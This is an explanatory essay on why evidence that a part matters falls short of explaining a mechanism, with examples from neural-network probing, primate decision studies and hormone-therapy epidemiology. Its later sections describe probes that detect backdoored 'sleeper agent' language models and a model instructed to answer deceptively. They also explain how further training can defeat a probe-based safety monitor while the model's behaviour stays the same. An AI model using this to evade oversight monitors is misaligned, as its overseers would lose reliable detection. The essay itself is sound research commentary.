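# Why evidence that a part matters does not show how a mechanism works

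## What it takes to know how something works

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities, organised in a particular way, produce some phenomenon. Cells have mechanisms for building proteins, and a pocket calculator has one for computing a product. Much of science is a search for mechanisms, but much of the evidence scientists gather along the way concerns only whether some part or exposure makes a difference to an outcome. People with damage to certain brain regions lose the ability to speak. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. When researchers switch off one component of an artificial neural network, the network may stop performing some task. Such findings can be well established and still leave open how the speech, the cancer or the task performance comes about. Explaining how a mechanism works takes further evidence than showing that a part matters, and the step from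 one to the other tends to go wrong in similar ways in neuroscience, epidemiology and research on neural networks.

### Three questions about one part

Suppose a calculator multiplies whole numbers from 0 to 12, and an investigator removes its memory chip. Every product now comes up as an error, so the chip matters to multiplication. The keys still register and the display still shows whatever someone types, so the chip contributes somewhere between reading the two numbers and showing the result. Neither finding shows how it contributes. The chip might hold a table of all the products, a running total while some other circuit does the adding, or the instructions that the processor runs.

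Some purposes don't require knowing how a system works. A repairer only needs to know which chip to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) allows that citing smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if nobody describes what links the two, because one kind of explanation only has to relate an outcome to its causes. A single difference-maker (something whose alteration would alter the outcome) can be enough for that. Explaining a system's own capacity takes more. A model that gives only the inputs, the outputs and whatever modulates them redescribes the capacity without explaining it. For example, it is true that the calculator returns the product of the two numbers, but this only restates the capacity to be explained.

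### Parts, activities and organisation

Much of the recent philosophical work starts from a definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do, such as binding, opening or rotating. Organisation covers where the entities sit, how they face one another, and the order, rate and duration of their activities. When one nerve cell signals to another across a synapse, for instance, it releases molecules that diffuse over a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and change its voltage. If the cells were too far apart, diffusion would not carry the signal, so the spacing is as much a part of the explanation as the molecules are.

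If A → B → C stands for a mechanism, the arrows stand for activities. An investigator who cannot say what activity an arrow represents has a gap in the explanation at that point, no matter how well they know A, B and C. By this standard, the memory chip experiment has supplied an entity and a rough location, but no activity. Later definitions are looser in places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as common ground a definition that drops the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once, and philosophers still dispute whether a mechanism is anything more than a detailed set of dependencies. But nearly all the definitions include parts, activities and organisation.

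An account can have all three and be false. Machamer and colleagues illustrate this with the history of research on protein synthesis. Proteins are chains of amino acids in a definite order, and in the early 1950s nobody knew what determined that order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed the energy supply and the site of assembly but contained no ordering step. Machamer and colleagues call it a sketch, meaning an account with known gaps. The physicist George Gamow suggested that the amino acids might be ordered by dropping into differently shaped holes along the DNA molecule. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, because biochemical evidence associated the forming proteins with RNA. Each hole would admit one kind of amino acid, and neighbouring amino acids would bond to form a protein in the right order.

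The proposal that holes in RNA set the order of amino acids described a complete mechanism and fitted the evidence that RNA was involved, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, the particles where proteins form, and ribosomal RNA turned out to be very similar from species to species, while DNA sequences differed greatly. Holes in such similar molecules could hardly produce such different proteins. In the later account, messenger RNA carries the order from DNA, and transfer RNAs bring the amino acids by forming weak bonds with matching stretches of the messenger. The finding that RNA mattered still held after the explanation of what it did was replaced.

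Philosophers call an account like Watson's a "how-possibly" account because it describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, whereas a "how-actually" account describes the ones that do. A how-possibly account may happen to be correct, but showing that it is requires evidence about the intermediate steps. The sense of understanding it gives is not enough, since the supposed holes in RNA made protein synthesis perfectly intelligible.

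### Two machines that multiply

One version of the calculator, the table machine, stores all 169 products of the whole numbers from 0 to 12. Given 7 × 8, it goes to row 7, column 8, and reads off 56. Another version, the adding machine, starts a running total at zero and adds the first number as many times as the second number indicates. Given 7 × 8, it passes through 7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49 before reaching 56. The two machines return the same answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 12, so tests within that range cannot distinguish them if they record only the answers.

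Removing the memory chip also won't show whether a machine multiplies by looking up products in a table or by repeated addition. The chip stores the products in the table machine and the running total in the adding machine, so removing it stops multiplication in both.

The two machines differ in their intermediate values and running times. The number 21 appears inside the adding machine on the way to 56 but never inside the table machine, which holds only an address and the content of one cell. The table machine takes about the same time for any pair. The adding machine's time depends on the order of the numbers, because it needs twelve additions for 2 × 12 but only two for 12 × 2.

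The two machines also make different errors, though some overlap. A damaged cell in the table makes the answer to 7 × 8 wrong every time, by any amount, but does not affect 8 × 7, which has its own cell. If the adding machine loses a carry, its total is ten short from then on, and 7 × 8 comes out as 46. If it counts one step too many, it returns 63. The table machine also returns 63 if it reads the neighbouring column, so that error alone does not show which machine made it. Telling them apart takes a collection of errors, because miscounting on 7 × 8 yields only multiples of 7, whereas reading a neighbouring cell sometimes yields 48 or 64, from the rows above and below.

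Then there are numbers outside the table. Asked for 13 × 4, the table machine has no row to go to, and either reports an error or returns the content of some unrelated cell. The adding machine returns 52. (A correct answer here rules out the plain table without proving repeated addition. A machine that stores only the products of single digits and combines them by long multiplication, as schoolchildren do, would also return 52.)

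Knowing how a machine works, and not only that its past answers were correct, helps us predict how it will handle untried cases and what form its failures will take. It also helps us decide what to change. To extend the range to 13, an engineer has to add 27 entries to the table machine but can leave the adding machine alone.

### Marr's three levels

The two machines both multiply. A scheme from vision research provides terms for describing what they share and how they differ. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio argued that the central nervous system needs to be described at four nearly independent levels, though the version that became standard has three.

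The top level is the problem the system solves, which covers what it computes and why that computation suits the task. Multiplication suits a shop that sells eight items at the same price, and addition alone would not. The middle level is the algorithm, which includes the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs, since a procedure that is easy with Arabic numerals may be impractical with Roman ones. The bottom level is the physical realisation, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. The table machine and the adding machine are the same at the top level but differ in the middle. Two adding machines, one of brass and one of silicon, differ only at the bottom.

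Poggio later recalled that the top level of an earlier scheme was the organism's behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation. The change matters because a list of what a system does can leave out the problem that the behaviour solves.

The question "How does it work?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the level of explanation. Molecular biologists usually want the physical steps, and they generally stop at molecules and chemical bonds, which their field takes as given. People who ask how a computer program works nearly always want to know the algorithm.

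### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program of that kind, except that no programmer wrote its procedure. Its basic element is the unit, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights w and the constant b by adjusting them in small steps to improve the network's outputs. Units at the same stage form a layer. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer produces the network's output. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers a layer holds while the network processes an input.

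Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are a type of network called a transformer. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Components within the layers, called attention heads, move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then uses those weights to mix the information from those positions and bring it in.

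*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives an example of a mechanism made of such parts. A model that has read "ABABA" can predict "B" using induction heads: some heads find an earlier "A", and others work with them to attend to the token after it. This explanation names entities, activities and an order, but it covers only part of the path from input to output. It leaves out how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting "B". The paper also finds four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", from a strict one that requires causal mechanisms to a loose one that includes all research on interpreting AI, so the label is a poor guide to whether a paper contains a mechanism in the sense used here.

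Researchers with access to a neural network can read every weight and activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. This gives them a more or less complete description of the network at the lowest level, but they still lack the algorithm, since a list of several billion unlabeled numbers isn't one.

### Pearl's three rungs

Marr's levels sort descriptions of a system, while the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy sorts causal questions by the evidence they require. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this hierarchy to language models that refuse harmful requests. Here, h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses.

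h and y are associated if p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they are, an observer can predict refusal from that layer.

In an intervention, a researcher sets a layer's activations, h, to a chosen value h̃ and measures the effect on refusal, y. The resulting distribution is written p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher sets h directly, overriding its usual causes. If refusal changes, the researcher can conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested.

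The counterfactual rung concerns a single case. If the model complied with a harmful request in one prompt, would a certain change in h have made it refuse? A positive answer supports a claim about that run, but does not by itself support the same claim about other prompts.

Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. The gap between rungs may be smaller for networks than for people, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. Joshi and colleagues still classify such experiments as interventional, arguing that a counterfactual also requires stating which other variables stay fixed.

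They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method behind them supports. This was a pilot study, and it assigned claims to rungs largely by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), which authors may use out of habit. The figure measures how often the wording allows over-reading, not how many findings are false.

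Even a counterfactual about a single case does not by itself show how a machine works. "Had the chip been missing during this calculation, the machine would not have returned 56" is true both of a machine that looks up the answer in a table and of one that gets it by adding.

### What makes evidence indirect

Evidence about how a mechanism works is indirect when we can draw conclusions from it only by making assumptions about steps that nobody has tested. The same result can therefore be direct evidence for one claim and indirect evidence for another. Pulling out the chip, for example, is a very direct test of whether the chip matters but a very indirect test of what it does. Most of the evidence that researchers offer for mechanisms in brains, populations and networks comes from probes, adjusted associations or interventions, each of which relies on different assumptions.

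A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a system's internal states. High accuracy shows that an outside observer can extract the information from those states. To conclude that the system uses the information, one has to assume that later steps read it, and they may not. For example, the calculator's keypad circuit does no multiplication, but a probe on it could predict perfectly whether the product will be even, because the two typed numbers determine that.

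When epidemiologists cannot experiment, they often have to rely on adjusted associations. They compare people who are alike on the measured confounders (common causes that make exposure and outcome vary together) and check whether the exposure is still associated with the outcome. Interpreting any remaining association as an effect of the exposure assumes, among other things, that no important confounder went unmeasured. Even if these assumptions hold, the result may give no information about the steps between exposure and outcome.

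In an intervention, researchers change something and record what follows. They may remove a part, as with the chip, or insert a state. In the adding machine, someone could wait until the running total for 7 × 8 reaches 21, overwrite it with 28, and find that the machine returns 63 instead of 56. This reveals much more about how the machine works than removing the chip does, because it shows that the running total at that point feeds into the answer as repeated addition requires. But it tests only one step in one calculation, and the claim that the machine multiplies by repeated addition covers every step in every multiplication.

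## Probe accuracy: information that is present but may not be used

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property that a network might keep track of, such as whether a word is a noun, and collects examples with known labels. They run the network on each example, record the activations h at one layer, and set some of the examples aside. On the rest they fit a small classifier, most often a linear one:

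ŷ = g(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's parameters, and the network's weights stay fixed. The function g turns the weighted sum into a prediction, ŷ. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting W and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, then scores it on the examples set aside, because a classifier can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) trained a probe on a language model's wrong answers to medical exam questions to pick out cases of "overthinking", in which the model usually gets the question right but this time produced a long chain of reasoning and a wrong answer. The probe classified 71.6% of the errors correctly. But two thirds of the errors were of other kinds, so always guessing "not overthinking"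 would have scored 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. Liu's checks make chance a very unlikely explanation, so there is some signal, but it is much weaker than a reader would assume from the 71.6% alone.

Around 2019 researchers were more worried that a flexible probe might learn the property by itself instead of finding it in the activations. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, if a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its capacity to memorise could account for most of the 95%. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez,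 Wu and colleagues (2026), still recommends control tasks, along with the simplest probe that works. High selectivity is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

Neuroscientists have a counterpart to probing, called pattern decoding or multivariate pattern analysis. A volunteer looks at faces on some trials and houses on others while a scanner measures activity in many small cubes of brain tissue. The researchers train a classifier to tell face trials from house trials using the pattern across all the cubes in a region, then test it on trials that weren't used in training. They can also record with electrodes instead of a scanner, or decode a person's choices instead of the pictures the person sees.

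People often conclude from results like these that the system represents the property at that place and uses it there. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses the name "decoder's dictum" for the brain version of the first conclusion, which holds that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The conclusion about use also assumes that later steps read the information, which the probe's score can't test. When the property belongs to the input, deleting every layer after the probed one would leave the score unchanged.

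### A copy that nothing reads

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, that each hold 0 or 1. The output is whatever A holds. B copies A on 95% of inputs and holds the opposite value on the rest, and no other part of the network uses B. Over 1,000 inputs, a probe that reports B's value predicts the output correctly 950 times. If a researcher fixes B at 0 on all of them, none of the outputs change. In Pearl's notation, where y is the output, p(y | B) differs from p(y), but p(y | do(B := 0)) equals p(y).

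A control task wouldn't reveal this, because the probe on B has no capacity to memorise anything. The 50 inputs on which A and B differ do reveal it, because the output follows A every time and the probe on B gets all 50 wrong. In an ordinary test set, these errors are mixed with 950 correct predictions and look random. The researcher has to suspect that A exists, then find or construct inputs that separate it from B. If B copied A perfectly, no inputs could separate them, and the researcher would have to change one unit while leaving the other alone.

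Real networks can easily contain such copies. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which stays in a layer's activations even though no later step needs it.

### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, looked for mismatches of this kind in a vision transformer, which processes an image cut into square patches much as a language model processes text cut into tokens. The network keeps a list of activations for each patch and for an extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image and supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes on training or test images.

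They then used linear probes at each layer to try to predict the total count from a single object patch, from the CLS token, or from a patch of empty background. To test whether the network used this information, they took 20 pairs of images, such as a picture with two objects and the same picture with one of them missing. They ran the network on both images, copied some of the activations at each layer from one run into the same layer of the other, and checked whether the predicted count changed to match the image the activations came from.

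In the final layers, a probe on an object patch predicts the total with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch from one run to the other doesn't change the answer. A probe on the CLS token passes 90% by the middle layers, but copying the token changes the answer only in the final layers. Probes on object patches in the middle layers recover the total poorly, yet copying those patches can change the answer. When Huang and Chang took an object that appears in both pictures and copied its activations from the two-object run into the one-object run, the network's answer went from 1 to 2.

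The final-layer object patches look like unit B, with information that arrives too late for anything to read it. The CLS token in the middle layers is less clear. Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation, suggesting that other patches are still writing into it at that stage, which would weaken the effect of anything a researcher copied in.

The low probe scores for the middle-layer object patches may be more compatible with the patching effect than they seem. When the source picture had three objects and the target only one, copying over the shared object raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. A signal that raises the count without specifying the total would produce this result, and a probe that classifies the exact count among ten options would do badly on it. Still, anyone who had only the probe scores would have dismissed patches that the network was using. The evidence shows that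 a network can leave decodable information unused and can use patches on which a probe scores poorly, but it comes from one small network and very simple pictures, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe can also pick up a mix of information, some of which affects the model's output and some of which doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively by answering "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe, a single direction w in the activations of layer 20, separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

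To split the probe up, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Feature i has a direction dᵢ and, on a given input, a strength fᵢ. The probe's reading is then approximately a sum over features:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. They then ranked them again by how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" shifts when the feature changes slightly. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common, far more than the less than one expected by chance. But the other 88 features that lined up best with the probe were not among the 100 that most shifted the model's preference.

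The next experiment removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations and letting the model continue. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6% of statements, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The probe's reading showed the opposite pattern, with a relative shift of 0.24 when probe-only features were removed and 0.05 when shared ones were. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so the changed answers don't come from the model breaking down.

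The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. The shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18.1%. So this probe found something that affects the model's answers, and the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. But how well a feature lines up with the probe was not a good guide to whether it matters. Also considering how strongly each feature fires worked much better, changing 17.6% of answers with only 16 features.

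In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards "True" whether or not a statement is true, so the experiment did not find the mechanism of deception either. Tiwari and colleagues studied one layer of one model in detail, with one autoencoder, and a different layer, model or autoencoder might give a different split.

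### Decoder weights and signal sources

It is tempting to treat a decoder's weights as a map, with large weights marking the places where the signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that this fails with only two channels. Suppose channel 1 picks up a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

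x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. The decoder uses channel 2 to cancel the noise in channel 1.

A channel that looks useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83 and channel 2 alone at 0.04. The best combination of the two correlates at 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A channel that does carry the signal can also get a small weight. They imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

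For linear decoders they offer a repair, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. Up to scale, this gives the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, if s and d are independent, the result for channel 1 is the variance of s, and for channel 2 it is zero:

Cov(x₁, s) = Var(s)
Cov(x₂, s) = 0

The corrected map shows where the signal appears. It would still include unit B from the earlier example, which matches the output on 95% of inputs. A surgeon would therefore need other evidence to determine which tissue the patient needs.

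### The argument against the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reject the decoder's dictum, arguing that decodability is a poor guide to what a pattern of brain activity represents. One of their objections is that researchers often don't know what information the classifier has picked up. It will use anything that separates the two conditions, including differences that nobody had in mind when designing the experiment.

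Even when a probe decodes the intended information, the system may represent it in a different format from the one researchers infer. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded binary representations of numbers from decimal features, which was possible because a systematic rule links the two notations. Someone who concluded from this that the system works in decimal, when it actually uses binary, would be wrong about the representation. In Marr's scheme the representation is part of the algorithm, so they would also be wrong about how the system computes.

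The dictum has a reasonable argument behind it. A neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does, so if the classifier can extract a property from a region, a neuron that receives the region's output could extract it too. This is a good reason to prefer linear decoders, but it supports only the claim that the information is available. The classifier has advantages that a neuron may lack, such as correct labels to learn from and access to the whole region at once. There may be no neuron that combines those signals with those weights.

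Ritchie and colleagues would keep decoding but strengthen the inference by requiring that the decoded patterns also predict what the person does. This would rule out information unrelated to the task, but not unit B, which predicts the output 95% of the time. An experiment on monkeys suggests that brains may have something similar to unit B.

### Decision signals in the parietal cortex

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained monkeys to watch a moving pattern for about a second and report its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing ramps up or down as the monkey watches. The firing ramps faster when the motion is stronger, as a running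 total of the evidence would. Many neuroscientists had thought that LIP held such a total, or at least reflected it.

Katz and colleagues measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, at the sites where they had found the most typical responses. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, over 21 sessions, reduced it by 3.7%, too little to distinguish from no change, and the monkeys did not come to favour either target. Silencing LIP therefore did not detectably affect the monkeys' decisions, even though LIP neurons predicted those decisions much better than MT neurons did.

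A failed injection can't explain this, because electrodes next to the injection site confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet. The monkeys also chose the target on the affected side less often when they were free to look at either of two remembered targets.

If LIP doesn't compute the decision, its choice-related activity could come from feedback from areas that do. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* warns that correlations between neurons and choices may come from this top-down feedback. In mice, *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex* reports choice signals as early as the primary visual cortex and suggests that they have the same origin.

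Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) challenged this result in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys and tracked their choices trial by trial. Over the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain take over, and suspect that Katz and colleagues had silenced only some of the relevant neurons.

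Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it, but they had silenced less tissue, so the initial effect may have been too small or too brief to detect. The later experiment makes it hard to claim that LIP has no part in these decisions. It doesn't restore the old view, because a bias against one side resembles the neglect that patients show after parietal damage and could arise without LIP adding up any evidence about motion. Effects on sensitivity would bear more directly on whether LIP adds up that evidence, but they varied from monkey to monkey. Given both experiments, LIP probably contributes something to the choice and monkeys can learn to manage without it, which nobody could have inferred from the 0.70.

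### When prediction is all anyone wants

Some people who train probes can reply that they never claimed the system uses what they decode. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate decoding more than interpretable weights. If the interface reliably detects the intention to move a cursor, it hardly matters whether the activity it relies on causes the intention or follows from it.

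Barez and colleagues make the same allowance for safety monitors. Their example is a 2024 probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain year, appears in the prompt. The probe uses the difference in average activations between a few simple contrasting prompts, such as one where the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one where it answers "no". It separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 0.99, though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. A filter built on this probe only needs to raise the alarm at the right moments.

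Liu's medical study also supports the reply. Liu tried 29 ways of pushing the model's activations along fixed directions to correct its overthinking errors, and none helped. But a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct was still useful for deciding when the model should withhold its answer. The probe scored 0.716 on held-out examples from the original data (guessing would score 0.5). It scored only 0.610 on a separate test set, but still did better than the five other measures of uncertainty Liu compared it with. Liu attributes most of the drop to a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

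As that drop shows, a probe used as a monitor depends on a relation that may not last. A monitor on unit B is right 95% of the time only because B and A agree that often, and the network's output doesn't depend on that agreement. If new kinds of input reduce the agreement to 60%, the monitor's accuracy also falls to 60%. The network's output doesn't get worse, so nobody watching the output would notice that the monitor had failed.

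Changes in noise can have the same effect. If an electrode shifts so that channel 2 picks up the heartbeat d at double strength, while the brain signal s stays the same, the decoder x₁ − x₂ returns s − d instead of s. Its output then contains the heartbeat at its original strength, with the sign reversed.

Further training of the network is probably the hardest case. It can change B without hurting performance, since the network doesn't use B. If developers penalise the network whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training can easily reduce the penalty by changing B while leaving A and the behaviour as they were. A monitor on A would be more reliable, because training can't change A without changing the output, as long as the output still depends on A. So people who only want a working monitor may still need to know whether the network uses what the probe reads. Otherwise they have to keep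 testing the probe on newly labelled cases, including ones from the changed conditions.

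## Adjusted associations and mediators in epidemiology

A probe's accuracy measures an association, and researchers who doubt that it means anything can change the activations and observe the effect. Epidemiologists can't make people smoke for thirty years, so they often have to rely on adjusted associations.

Explaining how an exposure produces a disease takes two steps beyond finding an adjusted association. The first is to show that the exposure has a causal effect, meaning that changing it would change how many people fall ill. The second is to show how that effect comes about, including the intermediate changes in the body. A randomised trial can establish the effect without showing anything about how it comes about.

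### How adjustment works

Suppose that 400 of 500 rich women and 100 of 500 poor women take a drug that has no effect on heart disease. With or without the drug, 2% of the rich women and 6% of the poor women get heart disease. That makes 14 cases among the 500 women who take the drug and 26 among the 500 who don't, so the drug seems to cut the risk almost in half. Wealth is the confounder, because it affects both who takes the drug and who gets ill.

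To adjust for wealth, researchers find the risk among drug-takers within each group, then average the two risks, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. They do the same for the women who don't take the drug. With T for the exposure, Y for the outcome and C for the measured confounders, the formula is:

p(y | do(T := t)) = Σ p(y | T = t, C = c) p(C = c)

The sum is over all values c of C. It is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.04 for the drug-takers and the same for the other women, so the apparent benefit disappears. Published studies usually use a regression model instead, which can adjust for many confounders at once.

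The left side of the formula describes an intervention, while the right side contains only observable quantities. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding justifies this step from Pearl's first rung to his second. Within each group, the people who take the drug must not differ systematically from the rest in how they would have fared with it or without it. Each group must also include both people who take the drug and people who don't, so that they can be compared. If diet also affected both drug-taking and heart disease, and nobody had recorded it, the calculation would still produce an answer, but it would be wrong. Nobody could detect the mistake from the data, because nobody observes how a woman who took the drug would have fared without it.

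Adjusting for every recorded variable can create errors. Adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the exposure has its effect, removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. If smoking causes cancer by depositing tar in the lungs, comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar will make smoking look safer than it is.

Adjusting for a common effect of two unrelated variables can create an association between them. For example, suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect 100 people in 1,000, with 10 people having both, and a hospital admits everyone who has either illness and no one else. Of the 190 patients, 100 have the first illness, and 10% of those also have the second. The other 90 all have the second, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A researcher who studied only patients would conclude that each illness strongly protects against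 the other.

Researchers often can't tell from statistics alone whether a variable is a common cause of T and Y or a mediator between them. Both can produce exactly the same correlations, but adjusting is right only for the common cause. To choose what goes into C, researchers need to already know something about what causes what.

### Hormone therapy and coronary heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause and prevents bone loss. In the 1980s it also seemed to protect the heart, and American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. A 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies found that the relative risk of coronary heart disease (the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users) was 0.70 for women on oestrogen alone (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66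 for women on oestrogen with progestin (0.53 to 0.84). Users therefore had about a third less disease than non-users.

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. Results published in 2002, after five years of follow-up, showed a hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates in the two groups) of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63, and 1.41 for stroke. The coronary interval only just excludes no effect, so the result is fairly weak evidence of harm, but it is strong evidence against a one-third reduction. The narrow confidence intervals around the earlier estimates had not ruled out bias, because they account only for chance.

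Confounding is an obvious possible explanation. Women who seek out a preventive treatment and keep taking it may well be richer and healthier to begin with, in ways that no questionnaire fully captures. This probably explains part of the discrepancy, but later work drew attention to a problem with when the studies started follow-up.

Many observational studies enrolled women who were already taking hormones and compared them with women who weren't. In the trials, as *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* describes, the risk of a heart attack rose in the first years of treatment and the hazard ratio then fell. Most current users in the observational studies had already passed through the dangerous period before anyone started following them. When researchers took the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative and divided its users by how long they had been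 on hormones, the coronary results became consistent with those of the trial. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* describes the problem as a mismatch of questions, since the trial compared starting treatment with taking a placebo and the observational studies compared time on hormones with time off them. (Epidemiologists now often avoid this by designing an observational study to imitate a specific trial.)

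The HERS trial, which tested combined therapy in women who already had coronary disease, found the same pattern over time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives its hazard ratio as 0.99 overall, but 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in years four and five. The review cautions that these year-by-year comparisons lose the protection of randomisation, so the pattern may not reflect early harm followed by late benefit.

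In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 women, and one group takes a drug. In each group, 100 women are frail and the rest never have heart attacks. A frail woman who hasn't yet had an attack has a 30% chance of one each year. The drug raises that chance to 60% in the first year and has no effect afterwards. In the first year, 60 treated women and 30 untreated women have attacks. That leaves 940 treated women who haven't had an attack, of whom 40 are frail, and 970 untreated women, of whom 70 are frail. In the second year, 12 of the remaining treated women and 21 of the remaining untreated women have attacks. The second-year risk is therefore 41% lower among the treated women, although the drug never protected anyone.

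An observational study that enrolled these women at the start of the second year would show only the apparent protection. The error would be the same as that of the researcher in the hospital. Both the treatment and frailty affect whether a woman is still free of heart disease after a year, so selecting only women who are leaves fewer frail women in the treated group. The ratios alone cannot show whether the late fall in the real trials comes from this kind of selection, a delayed benefit or both.

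The trials may also have studied women in whom the treatment works differently. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 randomised trials and 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019, and found that the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease. In HERS the mean age was 66.7. Hormones might harm arteries that are already diseased but do little harm, or even some good, in women who start soon after menopause. If so, both sets of results could be partly right for the women studied. Both types of study found that hormones increase blood clots in the veins, with a relative risk of about 1.70 in the trials and 1.32 in the observational studies, so the observational studies were not misleading on every outcome. They differed most from the trials on heart attacks, where the early risk and the state of the arteries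 matter most.

The Women's Health Initiative estimated the average effect of starting combined hormone therapy among women like its participants. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show what the hormones do to an artery.

### Direct and indirect effects

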